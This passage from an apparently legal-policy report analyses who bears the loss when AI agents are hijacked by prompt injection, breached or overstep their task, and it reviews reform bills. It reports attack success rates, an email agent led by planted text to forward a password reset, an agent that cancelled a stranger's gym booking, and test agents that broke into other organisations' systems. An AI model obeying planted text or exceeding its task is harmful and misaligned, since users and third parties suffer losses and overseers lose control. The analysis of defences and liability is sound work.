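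| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Up to 64 attempts, with rewriting | 65.23% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | No safeguards | 3.8% |
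| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Current safeguards | 0% |

Anthropic tests its own product and counts only the attacks that reached the model, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others, but they show rapid improvement on the same test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for the same model in 129 browser scenarios, but 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. It adds that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

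The number of attempts explains much of the variation. The operator of a web page usually can't watch a stranger's agent fail and then revise the text, but an attacker can subscribe to the same agent and practice on it. Even a rate of 0.49% would mean about 49 successful attacks if agents met pages like those in the study 10,000 times.

### What a user can claim from the provider

A user who loses an account has several possible claims against the company that made the agent. *Agentic AI Part II*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that product liability and negligence will become the main ones.

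| Claim | What the user must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The provider took less than reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Many courts refuse compensation for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defect in the agent's design or warnings caused harm | The law mainly covers injury and damage to property, and a court may treat the agent as a service |
| Warranty | The agent fell short of a promise about its quality | Terms that supply the agent "as is" |
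| Data-breach law | Poor security let someone take personal data | It covers only certain data, and many statutes give individuals no right to sue |
| Consumer protection | A misleading claim or an unfair practice caused the loss | The provider has usually warned about the risk |

The economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, is a particular problem for account holders because most of them lose money and time but suffer no physical harm. In Sheen v. Wells Fargo (2022), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a borrower who accused a bank of carelessly handling loan applications, and held that he could not use negligence law to get around the limits of the contract. A provider would argue that its contract with the user should likewise govern a dispute about its agent.

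Strict liability would let users recover damages without proving carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law. Proving negligence may be easier than it sounds. Anat Lior, also a law professor, points out that a court can infer fault from an accident itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. The comparison works for an agent that emails a password to a stranger, but less well for one that does something its user might have wanted.

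The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* describes Assembly Bill 316, a California law under which companies that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by blaming the technology. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm or that others share responsibility. A European directive that takes effect for new products this month makes software makers strictly liable for some harms, including damage to property and private data, but not for money that a thief spends.

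The provider's terms then reduce whatever claims are left. A clause like Google's, which holds the user responsible for Gemini's actions, is reasonable when a user regrets a purchase. It is hard to justify when the agent followed a stranger's instructions, because the user had no more control over that than the provider did, and probably less.

Many consumer contracts also cap damages, often at about what the customer has paid, and require arbitration. In California, a company can't exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or willful injury, and courts generally won't enforce a release for gross negligence. Arbitration clauses are harder to avoid. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against class action bans in consumer arbitration contracts. Thousands of users who each lose $60 in the same way may therefore have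 to bring separate cases.

The agent provider's terms bind only the people who accepted them. A shop that ships goods to a thief hasn't accepted them, so a liability cap or arbitration clause in those terms doesn't stop the shop from suing the provider.

### When planted text turns the agent

The attacker is the easiest party to hold liable in theory. A person who writes text to make someone else's agent access an account intends the access and has no one's permission. As with malware, it shouldn't matter that the attacker's own computer never contacts the platform. If the text was meant to steal, prosecutors can add charges under the CFAA's fraud provision and the wire fraud statute. But they have to link the text to a person, who may be abroad. A user who finds the attacker and sues under the CFAA has to meet the $5,000 loss threshold, and the price of stolen goods doesn't obviously count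 toward it.

The provider will argue that the attacker's crime caused the loss. Courts usually reject that defense when the risk of that crime is the reason more care was needed, which is a fair description of prompt injection. Providers' own warnings about prompt injection show that they foresaw it. A warning may therefore help the user prove negligence even if it defeats a claim that the company misled the user.

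Whether the provider was careless depends on which precautions were available and what they cost. American judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of harm times its size. Chen and colleagues built a detector that costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 contains planted text, the text works 1% of the time, and the average loss is $900. The expected loss would then be $0.90 per 1,000 pages.

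1. In 1,000 pages, the agent meets 0.1 pages with planted text on average.
2. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1% × $900, or $0.90.
3. The detector costs $0.18, so it looks like an obvious precaution.
4. The detector also flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in its best format, or about 13.5 per 1,000. If each false alarm costs the user ten cents' worth of time, that adds $1.35, which is more than the expected loss.

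The legal argument will therefore probably be about false alarms rather than the price of software. General-purpose models did worse than the detector, with GPT-5.5 wrongly flagging 19% to 21% of harmless pages. A provider can avoid most of the annoyance of false alarms by checking only before risky steps, such as sending a message or changing a password. Anthropic uses a similar check, which compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Now that such checks exist, a provider without one will have more trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

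Chen and colleagues also found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed planted text, the same model recognized the text as an attack when asked only to classify the page. A user could argue from this that a separate check would probably have prevented the loss.

The user is rarely at fault here. The text is often invisible to people, and reading every page before the agent does would defeat the purpose of using one. A provider could argue that the user's carelessness contributed to the loss if the user had switched off confirmations or ignored an alert, but in most states this would reduce the compensation rather than eliminate it. The platform may also point out that its terms prohibited the agent, but to recover damages for that breach, it would have to show that the breach caused the loss.

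A claim that the platform should have detected the fraud will often fail, because the session was valid and appeared to come from its customer. The claim is stronger if the session did something unusual, such as changing the password and the delivery address within a minute, and the platform did not ask for further proof of identity. The platform can also raise its own disclaimers and the economic loss rule as defenses.

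### When a thief breaks into the provider's store

Computer-misuse law applies most simply to a thief who breaks into a provider's servers, because no one gave the thief permission to enter. Using the stolen passwords or tokens to access accounts on the platform is a further unauthorized entry. The thief is again hard to find, so the claims that matter are against the provider.

These claims are stronger than those in a prompt injection case. In Dittman v. UPMC (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that an employer had a duty to take reasonable care of the employee data it stored online, and that the economic loss rule did not bar the employees' negligence claim. A user who has given a provider credentials for several accounts could make the same argument, though courts in some states disagree with Dittman.

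A California statute also lets consumers sue a business if its failure to maintain reasonable security allowed a thief to take their email address and a password that opens the account. They can recover between $107 and $799, or actual losses if higher, without showing that anyone used the password. Users elsewhere have more trouble suing if the thief hasn't used the password yet. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that people suing for damages in federal court need a concrete injury, and that a mere risk of future harm is not enough.

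Regulators can also bring claims over false promises about security, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated as deceptive. For instance, if Meta's encrypted version of Muse turned out to be readable by its staff, Meta would have to answer for the false promise as well as for any theft.

The user may have broken the platform's rules by sharing a password, but that did not make the provider's servers insecure. State breach laws generally require the provider to notify the user of the breach. The user's main duty is then to change passwords and tell the bank promptly, because delay can increase the user's liability for unauthorized payments.

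The platform can limit the damage by cancelling sessions and tokens once it learns of the theft, and it can do so faster if the provider signs its agents' requests. Token access should have made the Drift theft less harmful than a theft of passwords, but the thieves still used the tokens to copy a great deal of data. A token protects an account only if the customer and the platform set narrow limits on what it can do.

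### When the agent goes beyond its task

The gym case has no outside attacker, so responsibility could fall on the user, the provider, the model's developer or the gym's software company. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, lists much the same candidates and excludes the agent because "only a legal person can be liable at law."

In the United States, the CFAA would rarely apply to the provider, because every provision that might be relevant depends on what a person intended. Section 1030(a)(2) requires intentional access, and the fraud provision requires an intent to defraud. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires knowingly sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage. A provider that sells a booking agent intends it to book classes. It may know that agents sometimes make errors, but that is different from intending a particular entry into a stranger's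 booking.

In mid-2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that agents undergoing security tests had broken into other organizations' computers. Techdirt describes a general consensus that the laboratories probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), partly because no human decided to break in.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see more risk. They point to section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who accesses a computer intentionally and "recklessly causes damage". In their view, running a highly capable model with its safeguards switched off and a route to the internet could qualify. They cite two precedents:

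- In United States v. Morris (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university and government computers and did more damage than he had expected.
- In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), car owners adequately alleged intent against a manufacturer whose remote update had unintended effects on their cars.

This argument conflicts with the wording of the statute, which requires only recklessness for the damage but still requires intentional access. Morris and Porsche did not intend the harm, but Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to enter the cars. The provider of a straying agent did not intend the access or the harm.

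The argument is much stronger against a cloud provider that keeps entering a platform after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. That provider intends the access, which may be unauthorized under Power Ventures. If its agent then mistakenly cancels a stranger's order, the impairment of the platform's data could count as damage, and the provider would need only to have been reckless about causing it.

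The U.S. Code also bars civil CFAA suits over the negligent design of software, so a user or platform whose complaint is that the agent was badly made has to rely on state law. A June 2026 executive order, which Cohen and colleagues summarize, directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. The order can't change what counts as a CFAA offense, but it makes prosecution more likely when someone has committed one.

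The user's position differs because the user gives the instruction. The security researcher Florian Roth thinks Andrew shares the blame, since he asked to jump the queue when the gym offered no way to do that. However, the ABC reports that the agent had cancelled the booking before he asked. Intent would be much easier to prove against a user who read the agent's account of the flaw and then told it to remove the other people ahead of him.

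The user could still be liable for negligently letting the agent act without reasonable limits. A principal is usually liable for what a human agent does within the scope of the job, but software is a tool of the person using it, so a court would more naturally ask whether the user was careless. The practical obstacle to a claim in this case is that the loss was small. The person removed from the list lost a chance at a gym class, worth perhaps $30, and apparently never learned why.

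The gym's software company looks more at fault than either. Its system let one customer cancel another's booking, a flaw that a curious person could have found as easily as an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, says online services should now expect agents to find and exploit such flaws quickly (ASD, 2026). That advice makes it harder for a platform to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

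### When the user gives too much permission

A user who gives an agent access to an email account, a bank and every saved password when it needs access to only one shop increases the harm any other failure can cause. The platform can rely on its terms, which commonly make account holders responsible for activity in their accounts and require them to protect their credentials. American payment law gives careless consumers more protection than such terms do.

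ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and have a person approve what they do. A court could treat such advice as evidence of what a careful user does. But few users have read it, and providers advertise agents as needing no supervision.

The provider's responsibility depends on how the user came to grant the permission. Defaults matter because most people accept them. If an agent asks for access to everything when it needs only one account, the user can claim defective design or inadequate warning. The FTC could call the practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A provider that offers narrow permissions, explains them plainly and asks again before sensitive steps has a good defense.

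Anthropic's newer approach complicates that defense. Its browser agent used to ask the user to approve each action, but it can now approve actions itself when its safety check finds that they match the user's request. This is probably safer than asking users to click "yes" repeatedly, because people stop reading the prompts. But the provider now makes a decision that the user used to make, so it has less basis for arguing that the user should have caught the mistake.

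With free software, there may be no provider worth suing. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg News that the tool was "simply not done yet". Someone who runs unfinished software on their own machine takes on much of the work a provider would otherwise do. The AI model came from another company, but anyone suing that company would have to show that the model was defective, not just that OpenClaw gave it too much freedom.

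### A compromise from start to finish

Suppose a user in the United States has a cloud agent that sorts email. It can read and send messages, and its provider's terms cap damages and require arbitration. A message with planted text arrives, and the agent forwards a password-reset email from an online shop to the attacker. The attacker chooses a new password, enters the shop account and buys three things:

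- a phone for $900, on the user's saved credit card
- headphones for $200, on the user's saved debit card
- a $60 speaker, with the user's store credit

The user notices the next morning and calls both card issuers and the shop. By then the goods have shipped. The shop's payment company charges it $20 for each disputed card payment.

| Item | Amount | Who loses it first | Who bears it after the card disputes |
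|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | $900 | User | Shop |
| Headphones | $200 | User | Shop |
| Store credit | $60 | User | User, unless the shop restores it |
| Dispute fees | $40 | Shop | Shop |
| Total | $1,200 | User $1,160, shop $40 | Shop $1,140, user $60 |

The $1,100 loss moves from the user to the shop in two steps. First, the card issuers refund the user, because someone else made the payments without authority. Because the user reported the fraud so promptly, they would lose at most $50 on each card, and normally nothing. The exception for people whom the consumer "furnished" with access shouldn't apply, because the user gave the provider access to an email account and gave the attacker nothing. Second, the issuers take the money back from the shop. Card network rules generally make merchants bear the cost of fraudulent online orders, unless the shop used an extra identity check that moves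 the cost to the issuer.

No comparable rule protects store credit. The user depends on the shop's terms or its goodwill.

The shop can sue the attacker for the full loss if it can find the attacker. It could also try to recover from the user under a term that makes customers responsible for their accounts. But under the federal payment statutes, consumers incur no liability for unauthorized card payments beyond the capped amounts. The shop would have to argue that it was suing over the customer's carelessness rather than the payments, and a court would likely treat the two as the same claim.

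The shop could still sue the provider, alleging that a careful provider would have stopped an email agent from forwarding a password reset. The provider would reply that it owed the shop no duty to prevent financial loss, and that the shop let a stranger take over an account and spend $1,160 on the basis of one email. Suppose a court accepted the claim and assigned 60% of the blame to the provider, 30% to the shop and 10% to the user, in a state where each party pays only its own share. The provider would owe the shop $684. The shop would bear its own $342 and, because of the payment statutes, probably the user's $114 as well.

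No shop would sue over $684, but if the same text had hijacked the agents of 5,000 customers, the shop would have lost $5.7 million, and the provider's share would be $3.42 million. The provider's terms with users would not protect it from the shop's claim, but the economic loss rule might.

The user has lost a morning and $60 that they could try to recover from the provider. The cap may not matter for such a small sum, but the arbitration clause does. Such clauses often still allow claims in small claims court, though the filing fee could take a good part of the $60. The 5,000 users have lost $300,000 in total, but they can't combine their claims in one lawsuit if the terms ban class actions. They might instead file thousands of arbitrations at once, which puts pressure on a company that has agreed to pay the arbitrators' fees.

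If the provider's terms also required users to reimburse it for claims by others, it could try to recover the $684 from the user. A judge or arbitrator would have good reason to find that unconscionable, since the user would be paying for the provider's carelessness.

### Who should bear the loss

The argument for holding the provider responsible is that it can do the most to prevent the loss. It chooses the model, sees attacks on all its customers and can add a check for everyone in one update. The rate of successful attacks in Anthropic's test fell from 16.7% to zero or nearly zero in under a year, which suggests that such efforts work. A provider can also spread the cost of losses across its customers through its prices. Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a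 share.

Providers can object that full liability would make them pay for other people's bad security. The gym's booking system was faulty, and the shop in the example accepted one email as proof of identity. This is a good reason to divide the loss where the platform was careless, but it doesn't excuse a provider whose agent hands over a password. Full liability could also lead providers to forbid useful tasks, and developers of free software can't raise prices to cover it. The free software objection is stronger, and it may mean that the person who sets up such an agent should count as its provider.

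The argument for holding the user responsible is that the user chose the agent, set its permissions and benefits from its work. Bearing some of the risk also gives users a reason to keep their bank passwords away from experimental software. This argument is persuasive when the user read about a risk and switched off the protection, or gave the agent improper instructions. It is weak when an attacker plants text that misleads the agent, because the user can't see the text, can't test the agent and can't compare providers whose figures come from different tests. Long before AI agents existed, Congress also rejected the idea that careless consumers should bear the losses from payment fraud, partly because banks can prevent more of it than their customers can.

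The platform already pays in the worked example, and there are reasons to leave it that way. It decides how people prove their identity, it can hold a $900 order placed to a new address minutes after a password change, and it can absorb a loss that would hurt a household. Payment law has worked in much the same way for decades, and merchants have become better at spotting fraud as a result.

A platform that had forbidden the agent has a strong objection to paying for a risk it tried to refuse. In the example, the shop couldn't even have enforced a ban, because the agent was in the user's email and never visited the shop, which saw only a correct reset link. The argument for making platforms pay also relies on fraud departments like Amazon's, which small shops lack. If platforms had to pay and had no claim against providers, they would have another reason to block every agent they could detect,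 including the careful ones.

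## Proposals for reform

Most proposals for reform address either who can authorize an agent to access an account or who pays when an account is compromised. Courts could adopt some of them by interpreting the CFAA differently. The rest need legislation, and members of Congress introduced several relevant bills in 2025 and 2026.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
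| ACCESS Act | Sen. Warner | 2025 | Let people appoint a company to manage their social media and messaging accounts |
| AI LEAD Act | Sens. Hawley and Durbin | September 2025 | Allow product liability claims over AI systems |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Sen. Warner | July 21, 2026 | Let people use an agent of their choice on large platforms |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Gottheimer and Lawler | September 2026 | Have a federal agency publish standards for securing agents |
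| AI Agent Accountability Act | Sens. Hawley and Murphy | By October 1, 2026 | Make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking |

None of the bills appears to have reached a vote in either chamber. Any not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Wu's presumption of inherited authorization

Wu proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out a user's task has that user's authorization, wherever the software runs. Courts would ask "whose errand the agent was running", so a platform could defeat the presumption only by showing that a particular access served the agent provider's own ends.

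Wu gives three grounds:

1. **Agency law.** Account holders may send someone to act for them, as Kerr's agency test also assumes, and agency law already has rules for deciding whether the helper has strayed from the task.
2. **Van Buren.** A user who may enter an account doesn't lose that right by choosing software the platform dislikes. The platform's objection limits how the user enters, not whether.
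3. **Fair notice.** The CFAA is a criminal statute, and a user can't see which machine an agent runs on or whether the platform has objected to it. Software has no intent, so the law needs a person whose intent counts, and the presumption makes that person the user.

The fair-notice argument is stronger for users than for providers, because a provider that has received a cease-and-desist letter knows about the objection. Providers have a stronger argument from agency law, which explains why a cloud agent and a local agent that buy the same kettle should be treated the same.

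Facebook v. Power Ventures is the main obstacle to the presumption in the western states. Wu responds that the presumption first decides whose access the court is testing. The Ninth Circuit left that question open for cloud agents, so a trial judge in that circuit could adopt the presumption without contradicting precedent. Power would still lose because its campaign served its own interests.

The exception is harder to apply. Suppose a cloud agent buys the kettle as asked, and the provider then trains its AI models on the screenshots. Wu would apply the exception when a provider's use of a session "goes beyond what is instrumental to executing the user's immediate command", as training a model does here. But Wu also requires the platform to identify a particular access that served the provider, and every page the agent opened served the purchase.

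Training on those screenshots should not make the entry unlawful, just as the sergeant's corrupt motive did not in Van Buren. Privacy law and the provider's promises to its user should govern what happens to the screenshots. But if the agent opened 200 extra pages to collect training data, those visits would serve the provider's own purposes, and the exception should apply.

The platform's logs would record the 200 extra visits but not what the provider did with its screenshots. That information might emerge only when the parties exchange evidence. Wu draws a parallel with California wiretapping cases, in which some judges treat a vendor as an extension of its customer unless it uses the data for itself. Other judges ask only whether the vendor could use it that way. If courts borrowed that stricter test, a provider whose terms allowed training could lose the presumption even if it had never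 done any.

Platforms may also object that the presumption would protect a provider that is loyal but has terrible security. Wu replies that platforms could still block the agent, close accounts, and sue for breach of contract or over copying. This reply is convincing as far as the CFAA goes, because the statute was never a good test of a provider's security.

### Limiting computer-misuse law to broken barriers

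Congress could instead narrow the definition of the offense. The best-known attempt, Aaron's Law, is named after Aaron Swartz, a programmer whom prosecutors charged under the CFAA after he downloaded millions of academic articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before trial. Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced the bill that June and again in 2015, but Congress never passed it.

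Under the 2013 bill, a person would have committed the offense only by obtaining information without authorization and knowingly circumventing a technological or physical measure designed to keep unauthorized individuals out. Breaching terms of use or ignoring a letter telling them to stay away would not have been enough.

The best argument for this rule is that people can recognize a technical barrier more easily than they can track every company's wishes. Civil liberties groups want courts to reach a similar result under the current statute. In *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate* (Crocker, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the August ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the CFAA. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) explains that journalists' research tools, like agents, often depend on users who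 volunteer access to their accounts.

Critics of a narrower CFAA can point to Nosal's colleagues, who used a current employee's password and broke through no barrier in the ordinary sense. One reply is that a password check is a barrier to everyone except the password's holder, so borrowing the password for one's own purposes circumvents it. Another is that the jury also convicted Nosal of trade secret offenses, so his conduct would still have been punished under a narrower CFAA.

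This reform would only partly settle the question for shopping agents. Comet's update probably would not count as circumvention, because Amazon's barrier excluded a program rather than "unauthorized individuals". But when a cloud provider logs in with a user's password, the reform would leave open whether the provider is unauthorized. A drafter could solve this by copying Japan's exemption for people who log in with the consent of the password's holder.

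### Extending computer-misuse law to developers

Recent events have pushed some senators the other way. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an AI evaluation group, then investigated and found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would produce something close to a confession. But the CFAA requires a person's intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in.

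Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to close that gap. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would impose both criminal and civil liability. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report from Taiwan, the bill covers two groups:

- operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss
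- developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and who know or should know that their agent is capable of it

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that an amendment might not help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, thinks existing law may already be enough, because only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it didn't know what its agents might do. Neither point rebuts the argument for a "should know" standard, under which prosecutors would not have to prove that someone at the company had a guilty mind.

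Hawley also wants to make users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In the Australian gym case, Andrew would probably escape liability, since he had no idea that his agent would cancel a stranger's booking. The creator of free agent software might still be liable, because any capable agent can find the kind of flaw that allowed the cancellation.

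The bill's reported terms do not define authorization. If a cloud agent's purchase is unauthorized once the shop has objected by letter, a bill aimed at serious attacks could raise the penalties for a dispute over an ordinary purchase. Congress should therefore not extend the offense to developers without specifying whose permission counts.

### A right to use an agent of one's choice

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would override a platform's refusal to give agents access. Warner published a draft on June 29, 2026, and the bill went to the Commerce Committee on July 21 (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The draft would let every user of a large platform designate an agent to shop, post and change settings "on the same terms as a user" (Office of Senator Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers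 in any month of the past year.

The agent would not use the ordinary website. The platform would have to maintain a separate interface, and the provider would have to register with the FTC before using it. The platform could refuse an agent in limited circumstances:

- The provider has not registered.
- The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity.
- The user has withdrawn consent.
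- The agent fails security standards that the platform has filed with the FTC and that respond to a real threat.

A platform that refused an agent access under its security standards would have to report the refusal, explain it to the agent's provider and allow time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Platforms could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to cost, complexity and risk. A platform that gave its own agent an interface would have to give competitors an equivalent one, so Amazon, for example, could not reserve the best access for its own shopping assistant.

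Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares Warner's bill with Carterfone, a 1968 decision by telephone regulators that let customers attach their own devices to the phone network. The comparison is the best argument for the bill, because telephone companies also said that outside equipment endangered their systems. Regulators eventually answered that concern with technical standards instead of giving the companies a veto. Warner proposed a version of the idea earlier, in a bill that would let people appoint a trusted company to run their accounts on large communication services (Congress.wiki, *ACCESS Act of 2025*).

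Goodman's main doubts are practical. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest technology companies to make some services work with competitors' products, but enforcing it against Apple and Meta has been difficult. Goodman also notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter lets the president fire FTC commissioners, which makes it riskier to have the agency keep a list of approved providers. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that compulsory access may give attackers more ways into a platform. Warner's draft addresses the security concern through the filed standards but has no comparable protection against a politicized registry.

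The draft also has gaps:

- **Smaller platforms.** Most shops and banks have fewer than 50 million customers and could still refuse every agent.
- **Local agents.** Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with an agent that controls the user's own browser. A provider could therefore avoid its duties by staying out of the official interface, as it could under the CFPB's data rule.
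- **People who run their own agents.** The draft counts them as providers, so someone with free software on a home computer would have to register with the FTC to use the interface.
- **The CFAA.** The draft does not amend it, and preserves "any other privacy or security provision of Federal law". A platform could argue that this includes the CFAA. A court would probably find that a designated agent is authorized, but one more sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

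Neither the EU nor the United Kingdom appears to have enacted a general right to have an AI agent access online accounts on a user's behalf. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers only the services of a few designated companies. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closer. It lets ministers require companies in a chosen sector to share customers' data with authorized third parties and to let those third parties act for the customer. Ministers have to write separate rules for each sector, so the Act gives customers no immediate right to use an agent in an online shop.

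### A duty on agents to identify themselves

Amazon's terms already require agents to identify themselves, and Congress could turn that rule into law. None of the bills in the table would impose a general duty on agents to do so. Warner's draft would partly achieve this by letting a platform verify the identity and registration of any agent that used the official interface. CyberScoop describes the planned list of providers as a way to establish the human ownership of agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology produce standards, guidelines and best practices, which is not the same as requiring agents to identify themselves.

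The EU's AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and a California law restricts the use of undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes. Neither law covers an agent that places an order without disclosing that it is an AI, because the agent is dealing with a shop's server rather than a person.

A duty to identify agents would help platforms investigate attacks, but on its own it would also make agents easier to exclude, and honest providers would lose customers to those that disguised their agents. A legislature could avoid this by requiring identification only where the platform must admit agents that meet fair conditions, roughly as Warner's draft does.

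The definition would also need care, because password managers and screen readers act on web pages for their users too. One solution is to limit the duty to software that places orders or changes accounts without human review, similar to how the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an electronic agent.

### Access by agreement

Platforms such as Amazon would prefer to leave authorization to negotiation, with agents operating openly and accepting a platform's refusal. The best argument for this is that an agreement can settle security checks, fees, returns and responsibility for losses before anything goes wrong. Ryanair and Booking.com reached a deal after years of dispute.

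Wu describes an industry that is already moving this way. Shopify introduced Agentic Storefronts in December 2025, through which agents can find products and check out on its merchants' behalf. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol that September, and Google followed with its Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. A purchase under such a protocol works roughly as follows:

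1. The shop publishes its products, or a list of the functions it supports, in a format that agents can read.
2. The agent asks the shop's system to open a checkout, and the shop returns the price, tax and delivery options.
3. The user approves the purchase, and the agent passes on a limited payment token in place of the card number.
4. The shop accepts or refuses the order. It remains the merchant of record, the business responsible for charging the customer, delivering the goods and handling returns.

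The agent never enters the user's account by pretending to be the user, so the dispute about authorization disappears for those who take part. A shop that refuses outside agents, as Amazon refused Muse, will not offer them this route, and a small shop may lack software that supports it. Someone running their own agent has no business relationship with the shop and may not qualify. The protocols also focus on buying, so a user who wants an agent to find an old receipt, cancel a subscription or compare past orders may still need to give it access to the account.

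A platform's power to refuse agents is easiest to justify for a small shop that can't afford to vet them and whose customers have many alternatives, and hardest for a very large platform with its own agent. Warner's threshold separates these cases crudely, but it puts the burden on the companies best able to carry it. A right of access also needs some limit on fees, which could undo much of its benefit, as the dispute over JPMorgan's charges to data aggregators shows.

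### A duty of loyalty

Warner's draft also sets duties for agents that use the interface. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It must act with ordinary care and keep records that the user can see. It may not use the user's data for advertising, profiling, sale or "any other secondary commercial purpose", which would probably stop a provider from training on screenshots of the kettle purchase. No contract could waive these duties, even with a clause like Google's.

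The idea comes from a proposal by the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to treat platforms as "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. The duties would help most when the user can't see a conflict of interest, such as a commission that leads an agent to recommend a worse product. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to push providers away from advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees.

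Goodman objects that loyalty is hard to verify. Shoppers weigh price against quality, ethics and taste, so an agent's misjudgment may look just like favoritism. This is a serious problem when judging a single purchase, but less so when policing commissions, which appear in the provider's contracts and can be checked without knowing the agent's reasoning.

The draft's enforcement is weaker than its duties suggest. It places the duties on the agent, a program that can't pay a fine, and requires the provider only to maintain reasonable measures to make the agent comply. The provider is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, which might not include a single disastrous hijacking. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no express right to sue.

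### Strict or shared liability

Ohm urged senators to make AI developers strictly liable. The more cautious AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*. An account holder who sued would then no longer face the argument that an agent is a service, but the rule against suing over purely financial loss might still apply.

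Strict liability would make the provider bear the loss, as the party best able to prevent a hijacking. In the $1,200 email compromise, the provider would pay the shop its $1,140 and the user the remaining $60. If the shop was also careless, the law could reduce its recovery. If a court found the shop 30% at fault, the provider would pay $858 in total and the shop would bear $342.

Roll Call reports that several Republican senators raised a broader objection at the September hearing, stressing the need to keep up with China. That is a reason to avoid liability so heavy that nobody releases agents, but $858 for a stolen account is not obviously that heavy.

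### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would help when a liable provider cannot pay. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended it for operators of high-risk AI, together with strict liability and caps on compensation. The European Commission instead proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. There is a precedent for requiring insurance in PSD2, which already obliges payment services that access customers' bank accounts to carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

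Requiring providers to carry insurance might cost little per user in a normal year, but losses from planted text can arrive together. If a provider had two million users, and one in 1,000 suffered a $1,200 compromise each year, the expected loss would be $2.4 million, or $1.20 per user. One attack that hijacked 5,000 agents would cost $6 million, two and a half times a normal year's losses, perhaps in a single afternoon. Insurers have little history to use in pricing this risk, and if none would offer the required cover, the rule would amount to a ban on small providers. A cap that rises with the number of users would make cover easier to buy, but would leave some victims of a large attack without full compensation.

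### Extending payment-loss limits to agents

Regulation E, the rule on unauthorized bank transfers, could expressly cover agents by treating a transfer as unauthorized if an attacker controlled the agent or if the payment exceeded a limit the user had given the bank. The exception for people whom the consumer "furnished" with access would no longer apply to those payments.

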